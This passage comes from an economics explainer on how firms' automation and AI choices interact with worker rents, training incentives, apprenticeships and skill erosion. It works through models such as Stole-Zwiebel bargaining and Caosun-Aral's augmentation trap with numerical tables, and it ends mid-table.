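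The estimated share of the gain that disappeared depends heavily on π, the cost saving from automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure. They took a figure of 30% from research on industrial robots and applied it to every industry because they had no figures for other machines. With ρ at 0.35, the formula gives a gain of 0.405 and a loss of 0.35, so 86% of the gain disappears, close to their full result. If the true saving were 40%, about 65% would disappear, and if it were 20%, automation would have lowered productivity. The evidence that people lost high-rent jobs depends less on this number, so it is stronger than the evidence on productivity.

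Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries with higher rents automated more, as their model predicts. This does not show what employers intended, since they acknowledge that high-paying workplaces may adopt more technology for several reasons. They also had to assume that firms automated only routine tasks.

### Choosing a technology that weakens workers' bargaining position

Rents can influence how a firm organises work even when it replaces none of its workers. In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining*, Stole and Zwiebel (1996) analysed a firm whose employees can reopen pay talks at any time before production starts. The firm cannot train a replacement in time, so it has to share some of its income with whoever threatens to leave. The model is most realistic for small firms and for employees, such as senior engineers, who are important enough to negotiate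 for themselves.

*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), an earlier version, gives an example with two workers whose outside option is zero. The firm can choose between two designs that each produce 6 with both workers. In the independent design, one worker alone produces 4 and the second adds 2. In the joint design, one worker alone produces 2 and the second adds 4, because most of the work takes two people.

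In each negotiation, the firm and the worker split evenly what they would both lose if the worker left. With one worker the firm keeps half the output, which is 2 in the independent design and 1 in the joint design. This is the firm's fallback when it bargains with either of two workers. Each worker's wage w must equal the profit that the firm would lose if that worker left:

w = (6 − 2w) − fallback, so w = (6 − fallback) / 3

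Now add a wasteful version of the independent design, in which the second worker adds only 1.

| | Joint design | Independent design | Wasteful independent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with one worker | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Output with both | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Firm's fallback | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wage of each worker | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Firm's profit with both | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

The firm prefers the independent design, in which losing one person hurts it less. It would even choose the wasteful design over the joint one, giving up a sixth of its output for a higher profit. In this example, the motive to reduce rents lowers output per worker, so a manager or statistician would see the drop.

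A union that negotiated for both workers at once would split the total evenly with the firm. The firm would then earn 3 with either of the productive designs and 2.5 with the wasteful one, so it would have no reason to waste output. Unions therefore make machines that replace workers more attractive by raising wages, but by bargaining as one body they remove the firm's gain from making each worker easier to do without.

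Bargaining can also lead a firm to employ more people and fewer machines. Suppose the outside wage is 2, and one worker produces 6 while two together produce 7. A lone worker can bargain for a wage of 4, which leaves the firm 2. With two workers, each gets 2.33 and the firm keeps 2.33, so it hires the second worker even though that person adds only 1 and could have earned 2 elsewhere. Stole and Zwiebel also show that a firm buys too little equipment if the equipment makes each additional worker more valuable, because the workers can then bargain for part of the return. It buys too much if the equipment makes additional workers less valuable. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think misaligned incentives could leave firms investing too little in AI that makes human expertise more valuable, and this kind of bargaining may be one reason for those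 incentives.

Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, corrected Stole and Zwiebel's theory by showing that the step-by-step negotiation it describes leads to unequal wages. A worker who bargains early gets more, because the firm can recover part of any concession by paying later workers less. But the equal wages in the original theory are still the ones that nobody would want to renegotiate, and Brügemann and colleagues found another negotiation procedure that produces them. Under either procedure, the firm gains from a strong fallback.

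A firm can make workers easier to replace without making their jobs simpler. The firm in the example could move from the joint design toward the independent one by teaching each worker to do the other's part, which would leave both workers with more skill and less bargaining power.

### Good and bad jobs under AI

Another way to stop paying rents is to ask less of workers. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model jobs in which the employer can see the result but not the effort behind it. Careful work always succeeds, while careless work succeeds with probability q. The employer can refuse to pay for a failure but cannot fine the worker. If careful work costs the worker an effort worth C and careless work an effort worth c, the employer who wants careful work must pay at least

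(C − c) / (1 − q)

for each success. The payment also has to cover the outside option plus C. When careless work often succeeds, q is high and the employer must pay a lot to make care worthwhile.

Suppose a success is worth $100 to the employer and the worker's outside option is worth $30. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $40 of effort, while careless work succeeds 60% of the time and costs him $10. To get careful work, the employer must pay $75 for a success. This leaves the worker $35 after his effort, the same as he could expect from careless work and $5 more than his outside option. Fahn and colleagues call this a good job. In a bad job, the employer instead pays a flat $40 and accepts careless work.

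They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. In the next table, AI cuts the effort cost of careless work from $10 to $6 and the effort cost of careful work from $40 to $38.

| | Good job, no AI | Bad job, no AI | Good job, AI | Bad job, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | $100 | $60 | $100 | $60 |
| Pay | $75 | $40 | $80 | $36 |
| Worker's pay less effort | $35 | $30 | $42 | $30 |
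| Firm's profit | $25 | $20 | $20 | $24 |

Without AI the firm offers the good job, and with AI it offers the bad one. The firm's profit falls by $1, the worker is $5 worse off, and output falls by 40%. The firm would do better to keep AI out, but it may not be able to. A worker who secretly uses a chatbot under the old $75 contract gets $37 from careful work and $39 from careless work, so he stops taking care and the firm's profit drops to $15. The firm then does best by offering the bad job. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of firms paid for official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work.

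If the outside option were worth $27 instead of $30, the change would raise the firm's profit from $25 to $27 and cut the worker's earnings from $35 to $27. If the outside option were worth $50, the firm would have to pay well in any case, so it would keep the good job and earn $2 more with AI. Workers with few alternatives are therefore most at risk. When many firms switch to bad jobs, every worker's alternatives get worse, which makes good jobs even harder to sustain and can reduce employment.

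Fahn and colleagues describe this as a modern form of the deskilling that Braverman wrote about, since the bad job leaves less room for judgement and responsibility. But everyone in their model has the same ability before and after the switch. A less skilled person might be able to do the bad job, which would make it a case of job deskilling, but their result does not rely on hiring one. Output per worker also falls when the firm switches, so rising output does not hide the change.

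The model's central assumption, that AI reduces the effort passable work takes, is based on studies in which AI gave weaker workers the largest gains in writing, customer support and similar work. Those gains are related to a drop in effort but don't measure it. The model predicts that, where workers have few alternatives, incentive pay will shrink even for people who do the same tasks as before. Fahn and colleagues have not tested this prediction.

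### Rents are not the same as skill

Replacing a worker who earns $30 an hour with a robot that costs $26 an hour saves a firm $4 an hour whatever the reason for the wage, but the reason matters for the economy and for skill.

| Why the welder earns $30 | What her hour is worth elsewhere | Firm | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union contract | $20 | Saves $4 | Loses $6 |
| A skill that many employers want | $30 | Saves $4 | Gains $4 |
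| $10 extra for dangerous work | $20, plus $10 for safety | Saves $4 | Gains $4 |

Output per hour at the plant rises by the same amount in all three cases. Replacing the union welder with a robot eliminates her rent, but she may be no more skilled than the people who earn $20. Replacing a welder whose skill is scarce reduces the need for that skill. This is efficient, at least until robots have displaced so many welders that their skill is worth less everywhere.

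Firms can also have good reason to automate middle-paid work when workers earn no rents. In *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing 2026), machines take over tasks of intermediate complexity when low-skilled labor is cheap and machines are expensive to use for simple tasks. A firm might therefore automate its bookkeeping but not its cleaning. A minimum wage makes this pattern less likely because it raises the wages of people who do the simplest work. Since middle-paid jobs can disappear even without rents, their loss is weak evidence that firms automated to capture rents.

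Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest that rents and skill are largely separate. They estimated that college graduates and other workers earned similar rents in the jobs they lost to automation, although graduates lost far fewer jobs. In an extension of their model where workers in the same group differ in ability, firms still automate the high-rent tasks first, regardless of the ability of the workers doing them.

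The estimates cannot fully separate rent from pay for skill. Two men of the same age and schooling may differ in skill because one has spent ten years learning to set up a particular lathe. If a machine replaces that man and his pay falls, Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of similar people could count part of his loss as rent. Following the same people before and after they lose a job deals with differences in general ability, and it gave the lowest estimate, 20%, but that figure still includes pay for knowledge that was useful only in the old job. Workers with such knowledge are also unlikely to quit, so quit rates do not solve the problem.

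Whether the man lost a rent or pay for his skill hardly matters for total output, since his hour is worth only what he can produce in his next job, but it matters a great deal for deskilling. If he lost only a rent, his old work may have needed no more skill than his new job does. If he lost pay for what he knew about the lathe, the machine removed the need for that knowledge. The same ambiguity affects Autor and Thompson's finding that pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks, because some of those tasks may also have paid rents.

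When only one employer can use a worker's know-how, automating it serves both motives at once. If a machine keeps an ageing press running without the technician, the firm no longer has to pay her more than she could earn elsewhere, and it can put a less skilled person in her place. The firm's accounts would record both gains as a single saving in wages.

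## When a firm pays for training and when it does not

Economists call a skill firm-specific if only the worker's present employer can use it, such as knowing how to keep that firm's ageing press running, and general if many employers want it, such as welding. Teaching either kind costs money because an instructor gives up working time, and the beginner spoils material and produces less than an experienced worker for weeks or months. A firm that has to bear this cost and cannot recover it has a reason to prefer jobs that anybody can do.

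### Becker's result and the reply to it

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that workers pay for their own general training in a competitive labour market. A trained worker can move to any employer who will pay her what she now produces, so her current employer has to pay that much too. He gains nothing from training her and therefore won't pay for it. She pays by accepting a low wage while she learns, and earns the return later.

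Yet some firms do pay. German employers, for example, bear part of the cost of apprenticeships in skills that their competitors also want. In papers published in 1998 and 1999, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that firms will pay for general training if wages rise more slowly than output as workers become more skilled. Economists call this wage compression. The table compares the two cases with invented figures.

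| Worker's skill | Output per hour | Pay in Becker's market | Compressed pay | What the firm keeps with compressed pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $20 | $20 | $18 | $2 |
| Half trained | $26 | $26 | $21 | $5 |
| Fully trained | $32 | $32 | $24 | $8 |

Suppose full training costs $6,000 and people work 1,500 hours a year. In Becker's market the firm keeps nothing from either a trained or an untrained worker, so it will not pay for the training. But the worker gains $18,000 a year from it, and can cover the cost by working for $16 an hour instead of $20 for one year. With compressed pay, training raises what the firm keeps by $6 an hour, or $9,000 a year, so the firm recovers the $6,000 in eight months if the worker stays.

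A firm will pay for training only if the gap between a worker's output and pay widens as skill rises. In Becker's market, pay equals output at every skill level, so there is no gap. When pay is compressed, it rises more slowly than output, and the firm keeps more from each hour of a skilled worker's labor. A firm that kept $8 an hour from every worker, regardless of skill, would earn more than a firm in Becker's market, but training would not increase that amount.

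Several things can compress pay. Other employers may not be able to tell how good a worker is, so they offer her an average wage. Changing jobs takes time and money, and unions and minimum wages raise pay at the bottom more than at the top. The two theories therefore predict different effects of a minimum wage on training. A minimum of $18 would prevent Becker's trainee from paying for her training by working for $16. With compressed pay, a minimum of $20 would eliminate the $2 an hour the firm makes on an untrained worker, so training her would be worth $8 an hour to the firm instead of $6.

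When a skill is firm-specific, the firm and the worker have reason to share the cost of training. If a trained worker produces $32 here but could earn only $20 elsewhere, then at a wage of about $26 both lose if she leaves. The firm may still hesitate, because a worker with unique knowledge can bargain for more, as the technician does.

Neither theory gives a firm a general reason to want unskilled workers. Becker's employer earns the same from workers at every skill level, and an employer who pays compressed wages earns the most from skilled workers. But Becker's employer also has no reason to object if a new machine removes the work people used to learn from.

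### Learning to mind the looms at Lowell

In the nineteenth century, the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, used power looms to throw the shuttle and beat each thread into place, which hand weavers had done with practised movements. This was job deskilling, since a young woman from a farm could start work in a mill without having learned the craft. But the mills then depended on a new skill, because she had to keep several looms running at once, replace empty shuttles, and notice a broken thread before it spoiled the cloth.

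In 1842 the Lowell firms raised the number of looms per weaver from two to three. The economic historian James Bessen found that this change depended on what weavers learned at the machine, and that the firms paid for much of that learning. In a hypothetical example, an experienced weaver who keeps three looms running 90% of the time gets 2.7 hours of weaving out of each hour. A beginner whose three looms run half the time gets 1.5 hours, less than the 1.6 she would get from two looms running 80% of the time, so the owner gains nothing from the expensive third loom until she improves.

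According to Bessen, the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth fell by about 98% over the whole century, so a weaver's output per hour rose about fiftyfold. He credits part of this to better looms and a good part to weavers learning to tend more looms at once.

A weaver could have used the same skill in any other power-loom mill, so in the competitive labour market Becker assumed, firms would not have paid to teach it. But Lowell's labour market was not very competitive. Under its 1848 rules, the Hamilton Company hired everyone for twelve months and refused a regular discharge to anyone who left sooner, and other mills were reluctant to hire a weaver without one. This gave the company time to recover its training costs and limited what weavers could earn elsewhere. Experienced weavers were paid by the piece, so slower ones probably bore part of the training cost themselves.

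### Buying knowledge with cheap work

Becker's trainee has to live on low pay while she learns. Many beginners have no savings, and a bank cannot repossess knowledge if they fail to repay a loan, but they can offer work in exchange for training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo says the master trains the apprentice and, for a while, pays less than the apprentice produces.

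Law firms work in a similar way. According to the economist Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, a firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. At 2,000 hours a year, the lower rate brings in $800,000, which covers the lawyer's salary and the time that partners spend teaching. If software reviews the contracts, the beginner no longer brings in the revenue that covered the training.

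This differs from the deskilling of weavers because the junior jobs that remain may need more skill than before. The harm is that some people never get the chance to build skills.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), model how AI affects the training bargain between a master and a novice. In their model, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that ratio, the master has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make the career collapse.

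A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces F a year, people discount the future at a rate r, and training lasts T years. The apprentice works for nothing but can leave at any time and earn whatever he can produce. To keep him, the master must hold back enough knowledge that finishing the training is always worth as much as leaving. At time t the apprentice can therefore produce at most

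X(t) = F × e^(−r(T − t))

The master takes this output throughout the training, and its value to her at the start is F × T × e^(−rT). That value is highest when T = 1/r, in which case the apprentice starts by producing F/e, or 37% of a trained person's output. The master teaches this much at once because a complete beginner produces too little to make delaying the training worthwhile.

Now assume that nobody will pay for the work of a person who knows less than AI. If AI can produce less than 37% of F, nothing changes, because the apprentice starts above AI's level. If AI can produce more, the master must first teach the apprentice up to AI's level, which leaves her less knowledge to trade for his work. The table uses a discount rate of 20% a year, which allows for the chance that a career ends early.

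| Trained person's yearly output | AI's yearly output alone | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5.0 | $368,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| $200,000 | $160,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 | $179,000 |
| $500,000 | $160,000 | 3.1 | 5.0 | $920,000 |

If recruiting and starting an apprentice costs $200,000, training is unprofitable only in the third row. AI is just as capable in the last row, but it also makes experts far more productive, so the master has more to teach. Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling. His suggestions for preserving apprenticeships include subsidies, contracts that hold pay down for a while after training, and universities that bring graduates above AI's level before they start work.

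### Learning from weaker mentors

Garicano and Rayo's model has one master and one apprentice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy in which novices learn by working next to experts. Everyone is a novice in one period and an expert in the next, and ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Each expert's project contains a fixed number of routine tasks, N. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so a working expert employs N − I novices.

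Novices accept lower pay to work for better experts because the skill will pay off later. But pay cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide points to junior investment bankers who work 100 hours a week or more, and to the consulting firm McKinsey, which accepts about 0.6% of applicants. He acknowledges that such firms also select for talent.

In his illustration, N is 2.7 and I is 1, so each working expert employs 1.7 novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only the best 59% of experts (1/1.7) employ any. These experts train the whole next generation, which is why skill keeps rising. Then machines twice as productive as novices take over another half a task. Each working expert now needs only 1.2 novices, so 83% of experts train novices. All the novices still have jobs, but some have less skilled mentors.

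With Ide's other assumptions, output growth falls from 30% to 10% per generation.

| Generations after the automation | Difference in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about equal |
| 4 | 16% lower |

With a discount rate of 4% a year and ten-year generations, the total value of present and future output falls by about 17.5%, not counting the cost of the additional machines. The best experts automate too much because novices can offer them no more than free work to keep their places open. A study covering only the first generation would show a large gain and miss the later losses.

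The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size. The result also reverses if automation lets an expert supervise many more projects, since the best experts may then take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better. But he notes that researchers have not yet followed the young people firms turned away to see who they learn from instead, and his only evidence that graduates are moving to smaller firms is press reports.

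### An industry that stops learning

A firm that leaves some work to beginners bears the cost itself, while other firms in the industry may hire the people who learned from it. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, build a model around this problem. Workers learn by doing tasks instead of from a mentor, and their skill grows at the rate

φ = δ × (f − τ)

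Here f is the number of tasks in the industry, τ is the number firms have automated, and δ is how much people learn from each remaining task. Workers later become managers, who use the same technology to create new tasks. The skill is useful throughout the industry, and each firm employs many people, so one worker could not persuade the firm to leave more tasks to people by offering to accept lower pay. Firms therefore ignore the effect on learning when deciding what to automate.

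If the effect of learning on the job is strong enough, the same technology price can lead to two outcomes. In one, people learn quickly and give up a lot by leaving the tasks they learn from to become managers, so managers must earn much more than workers. This holds down workers' wages, which makes automation less attractive, and people keep learning quickly from the many tasks left to them. In the other, people learn slowly, managers earn only a little more than workers, and workers' wages are higher, so firms automate more, leaving people little to learn from.

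The next table applies the simplified model to an economy in which 3% of people leave each year. The other parameters are invented, and the price of technology falls by the same proportion in each row.

| Price of technology | Yearly growth in workers' skill, slow-learning outcome | Yearly growth in workers' skill, fast-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8% | 2.94% |
| Medium | 0.4% | 2.96% |
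| Low | 0% | 2.98% |

In the slow-learning outcome, cheaper technology eventually leaves no tasks for workers, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. In the other outcome, cheaper technology helps managers create tasks faster than firms automate them. Profits are roughly the same in both outcomes, so workers bear almost all of the loss from slow learning. Employers gain almost nothing from the trap, which counts against the idea that they prefer an unskilled workforce, but they have no individual reason to avoid it.

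A tax on all uses of the technology would discourage the creation of new tasks as well as automation. Afrouzi and colleagues instead recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. Their case depends on how much people learn from each task. If people learn little, the model has only one outcome and no trap. Afrouzi and colleagues have not measured which case applies to the real economy.

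Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) applies similar reasoning to current hiring. A firm that takes on few beginners today will lack senior staff in 15 years, and if every firm does the same, there will be nobody to recruit from other firms either. The article adds that senior people's knowledge of a particular firm and its clients cannot be bought from outside. The firm itself will suffer the loss of that knowledge, though, so a far-sighted firm would allow for it. No single firm can solve the problem for skills that move between employers.

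### Keeping people ready for when AI fails

A firm has another reason to preserve skill if it relies on AI that sometimes fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm whose workers are less skilled than its AI. The firm chooses how much to engage each worker, for example by having the worker check results or do some of the work by hand. The share of tasks completed correctly is

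(1 − π) × [α + δh(s − α)] + πs

The AI works with probability 1 − π, and when it works, it completes a share α of the tasks correctly. The worker alone would complete a smaller share, s. The worker's engagement, h, runs from 0 to 1, and δ is how much it changes the result. More engagement lowers output today because s is below α. When the AI fails, output depends entirely on the worker's skill.

Engaged workers learn, and workers who leave everything to the AI lose skill. By the next period a worker's skill becomes

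s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of loss. To preserve skill, engagement must be at least γ/(φπ + γ), which rises as the AI becomes more reliable, since workers then get less practice.

The firm pays a market wage for skill but needs the skill only when the AI fails, so it wants workers who are just good enough to step in. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the AI completes half of the tasks correctly when it works, and it fails 45% of the time now and 35% later. In this example, the firm's target for workers' skill is 0.25.

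| Worker's skill now | Engagement the firm chooses | Worker's skill next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Full | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.38 |

The firm trains its weakest workers and lets its best workers' skills decline. If the later failure rate is 30% instead of 35%, the target falls to about 0.08, and the firm engages nobody. More skill raises the wage bill every day but raises output only on days when the AI fails. Of the reasons for a firm to limit its workers' skill, this reason comes closest to the suspicion that firms want low-skilled workers.

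Singh and colleagues then add a second firm that pays the same wages. Workers can move between the two, and they prefer a job that builds skill, because skill raises their future pay. Firms now use engagement to attract workers, and it goes mostly to those close to the AI's level, because engaging them reduces output less and a little more skill adds more to their future wages. A firm that had concentrated on its weakest workers may therefore switch to its strongest.

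Mobility does not always increase training. If workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, competing firms train them less than a single firm would because, as Becker argued, other firms can hire workers away once they are trained. Two identical firms can also choose different levels of training. In one example, a firm trains its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while its competitor trains nobody, hires some of the people the first firm trained, and earns 7.73.

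If workers can move to other firms, a more capable AI leads firms to engage them more, because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI can lead firms to engage workers either more or less. Testing these predictions would require records of how firms divide tasks between people and AI and of which workers leave.

### Fewer beginners in AI-exposed jobs

The apprenticeship models predict that firms will hire fewer beginners where AI does beginners' work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study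 put the gap at 16%, and the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. The 19% figure compares two groups, so it does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs were dismissed.

Occupations differ in many ways besides AI, so it helps to know which firms adopted it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 made up 3.7% of the firms and employed 16% of the people.

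Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later it was about 9% lower at adopters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Comparing junior with senior staff inside the same firm gave a similar figure. The gap came from reduced hiring of juniors rather than more dismissals. Junior departures also fell relative to other firms, but by much less than hiring did.

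Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined the tasks listed in the job advertisements. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior jobs, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work. Senior staff's tasks did not measurably move into junior jobs. This suggests that, up to 2025, these firms had not used AI to simplify senior work so that beginners could do it.

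The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, sooner than most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate. If so, some of the decline could reverse if those expectations were wrong. They also tested whether higher interest rates caused the decline, and found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to rates.

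In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose working from home as another cause. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, are also mostly those that people can do remotely. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, they measured how much the junior share of hiring fell in occupations with high exposure to AI or to remote work, compared with those with low exposure.

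| By 2025, for a difference of two standard deviations in exposure | AI considered alone | Remote work considered alone | Both considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of new hires | about 5 points lower | about 5 points lower | Remote-work effect remains, AI effect shrinks sharply |
| Share of advertisements open to people with little experience | about 3 points lower | about 3 points lower | Remote-work effect remains, AI effect shrinks sharply |

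In many of the combined estimates, the AI effect could not be distinguished from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer beginners than similar firms that had not.

Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners because it makes them harder to supervise and slows their learning. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, and younger engineers benefited most. The AI and remote work explanations both concern the cost of training, since AI removes the useful work by beginners that offset this cost, and distance makes teaching less effective.

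Lambert and Schindler's results weaken comparisons between occupations more than comparisons between firms that did and did not adopt AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method removes influences that affect a whole firm equally and industry-wide influences that affect juniors differently from senior staff. Still, if AI adopters let more people work from home than other firms in their industry did, and hired fewer beginners as a result, remote work could account for some of Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9%. But most of the move to remote work happened in 2020 and 2021, while the gap in the payroll records was still widening in 2026, so firms would have to be adjusting their hiring very slowly for remote work to explain all of that widening.

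Other evidence is weaker or more mixed. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that matched surveys of actual AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. A better test would compare AI-exposed jobs done in the office with those done at home. If firms cut back on beginners equally in both, remote work could not be the main cause.

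## How using a tool can lower skill: a model of the firm's choice

A firm whose workers are already well trained must decide how much of their work to give to a tool. The tool may raise output at once, but workers get no practice from the work it does, so their skills may slowly erode. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) find that even a firm that knows this in advance may choose a level of use that eventually leaves output lower than before it adopted the tool, because the gains come early and the losses late.

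### Output now, skill later

In the model, a worker's skill S is what she would produce in a year without the tool. The firm chooses u, the share of her work that the tool does. Her output is

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first part is the work she still does herself, and the second is what she and the tool produce in the rest of the work. The constant α is the part of the tool's gain that doesn't depend on her skill, and β × S is the part that grows with her skill. The constant γ makes each increase in the tool's use less valuable than the last, because the firm gives the tool the easiest tasks first.

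When a tool drafts reports from a template, α is high and β is low, so a senior partner gets little more out of it than a new associate. In client strategy, α is low and β is high, because the tool provides little on its own but a veteran knows what to ask it. The same language model can therefore have different values of α and β in offices that do different work.

Her skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ × [full skill × (1 − u) − S]

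Without the tool, her skill S climbs toward full skill, the most she could ever reach. If the tool does half her work, S moves toward half of full skill. The constant κ sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. At κ = 0.3, half of the gap between S and the level it is moving toward closes in about 2.3 years.

The firm maximizes total output over time, discounting later output at a yearly rate δ. If δ is 0.10, a steady output of 1 a year is worth 1/0.10, or 10.

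The best choice is easiest to find when β = 1. Skill then adds the same amount to output whether or not she uses the tool, and output is simply S + αu − γu². An extra unit of skill adds 1 to yearly output, but this addition fades at the rate κ and the firm discounts it at the rate δ, so it is worth 1/(δ + κ) in total. Using the tool slows the growth of skill by κ × full skill for each unit of u. Multiplying the two gives the cost of lost practice, and the best usage is

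u = [α − κ × full skill / (δ + κ)] / 2γ

The firm uses the tool only if α exceeds the cost of lost practice. A more impatient firm puts a lower value on future skill, so it uses the tool more. The rule does not depend on the worker's current skill, so a novice and an expert with the same potential would use the tool equally.

### One worker and two people who might choose

Suppose that α, β, γ and full skill all equal 1 and κ is 0.3. The worker starts at full skill and produces 1 a year without the tool. If she plans for a ten-year career, she might discount at 0.10. The loss from missed practice is then 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and she uses the tool for 12.5% of her work. A manager who expects to stay for three years might discount at 0.33, which reduces the loss to 0.48 and raises usage to 26%.

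| | No tool | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to the tool | 0% | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output at the start | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | never | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value at the worker's rate | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |
| Total value at the manager's rate | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.24 |

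Under the worker's own choice, output after t years is 0.984 + 0.125 × e^(−0.3t). Its discounted value is 0.984/0.10 + 0.125/0.40, or 10.16, so she prefers using the tool to never having it. She does so despite steady-state loss, in which a tool raises output at first but leaves it lower in the long run than it would be without the tool. Telling her about the risk would not change her choice, because the calculation already includes it.

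The manager's choice, by contrast, leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime than if the firm had never adopted the tool. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. In this example, her lifetime value at usage u is 10 + 2.5u − 10u², which peaks at 12.5% usage and falls back to 10, its value without the tool, at 25%. The manager chooses usage above 25% when his discount rate exceeds 0.30. If the worker sets her own usage and discounts at the same rate as before, she can't fall into the trap, because she can always choose not to use the tool.

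The trap does little harm in this example. The worker's lifetime value is 0.3% lower than if she had never had the tool, and 1.8% lower than under her own choice. A manager who cared only about today's output would do far more harm. He would give the tool half of the work, output would rise to 1.25 and later fall to 0.75, and her lifetime value would be 8.75.

In Caosun and Aral's example, β is 1.3 and α is 0.8, so the tool helps skilled people more. The manager with a rate of 0.33 still uses it more than the worker would, 26% against 14%, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

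None of these people wants a less skilled workforce. The manager accepts the loss of skill because output is higher while he is there. An owner as patient as the worker would lose as much as she does, because both count the same output. The firm in the model by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, saves on wages when its workers' skill declines. The augmentation trap therefore supports the suspicion that a firm may let skill decline because the person who decides will have left before the loss arrives, which is weaker than the suspicion that firms want low-skilled workers.

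If so, the remedy is to make managers care about later years. Caosun and Aral suggest bonuses that depend on what a manager's staff can do years afterwards, much as some companies pay executives in shares that they cannot sell immediately. They also propose an experiment that gives some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year ones. Managers with short-term bonuses would be expected to use AI more, and their staff to lose more skill, but only with tools that are close to causing a long-run loss.

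### Skill that matters outside the firm

A patient employer can also cause the trap if workers value their skill for reasons that the firm ignores. A programmer may want to keep her ability because it would get her another job or because she enjoys side projects. Caosun and Aral include this value as a benefit of ω × S a year in the worker's payoff but not in the firm's calculation.

If the firm in the worked example discounts at 0.10, as the worker does, and chooses 12.5%, the trap occurs when ω exceeds one-sixth. That is, she loses from the tool if a unit of skill is worth more to her outside this job than a sixth of what it produces in the job. If ω were a third or more, she would choose not to use the tool at all.

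Caosun and Aral expect ω to be high for a software engineer in a city with many employers and low for one in a company town. The engineer in the city has more to lose if her skill declines, but she can also threaten to leave, which may force the firm to use the tool in ways that preserve her skill. The engineer in the company town has little reason to resist. This resembles the result that firms pay for general training only when workers cannot easily take its full value elsewhere. Here, though, the same lack of alternatives weakens the worker's reason to protect her skill.

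### Five outcomes

With β fixed at 1, the tool's effect depends mainly on α, the gain it provides regardless of skill. Caosun and Aral divide the possible outcomes into five regions. The last two columns of the table give the ranges of α for each region at a discount rate of 0.10 and two values of γ. They use γ = 0.15 for their map of the regions.

| Region | Usage | Long-run output | Their example | α if γ = 1 | α if γ = 0.15 |
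|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Unchanged | Plumbing, complex negotiations | up to 0.75 | up to 0.75 |
| II | Partial | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
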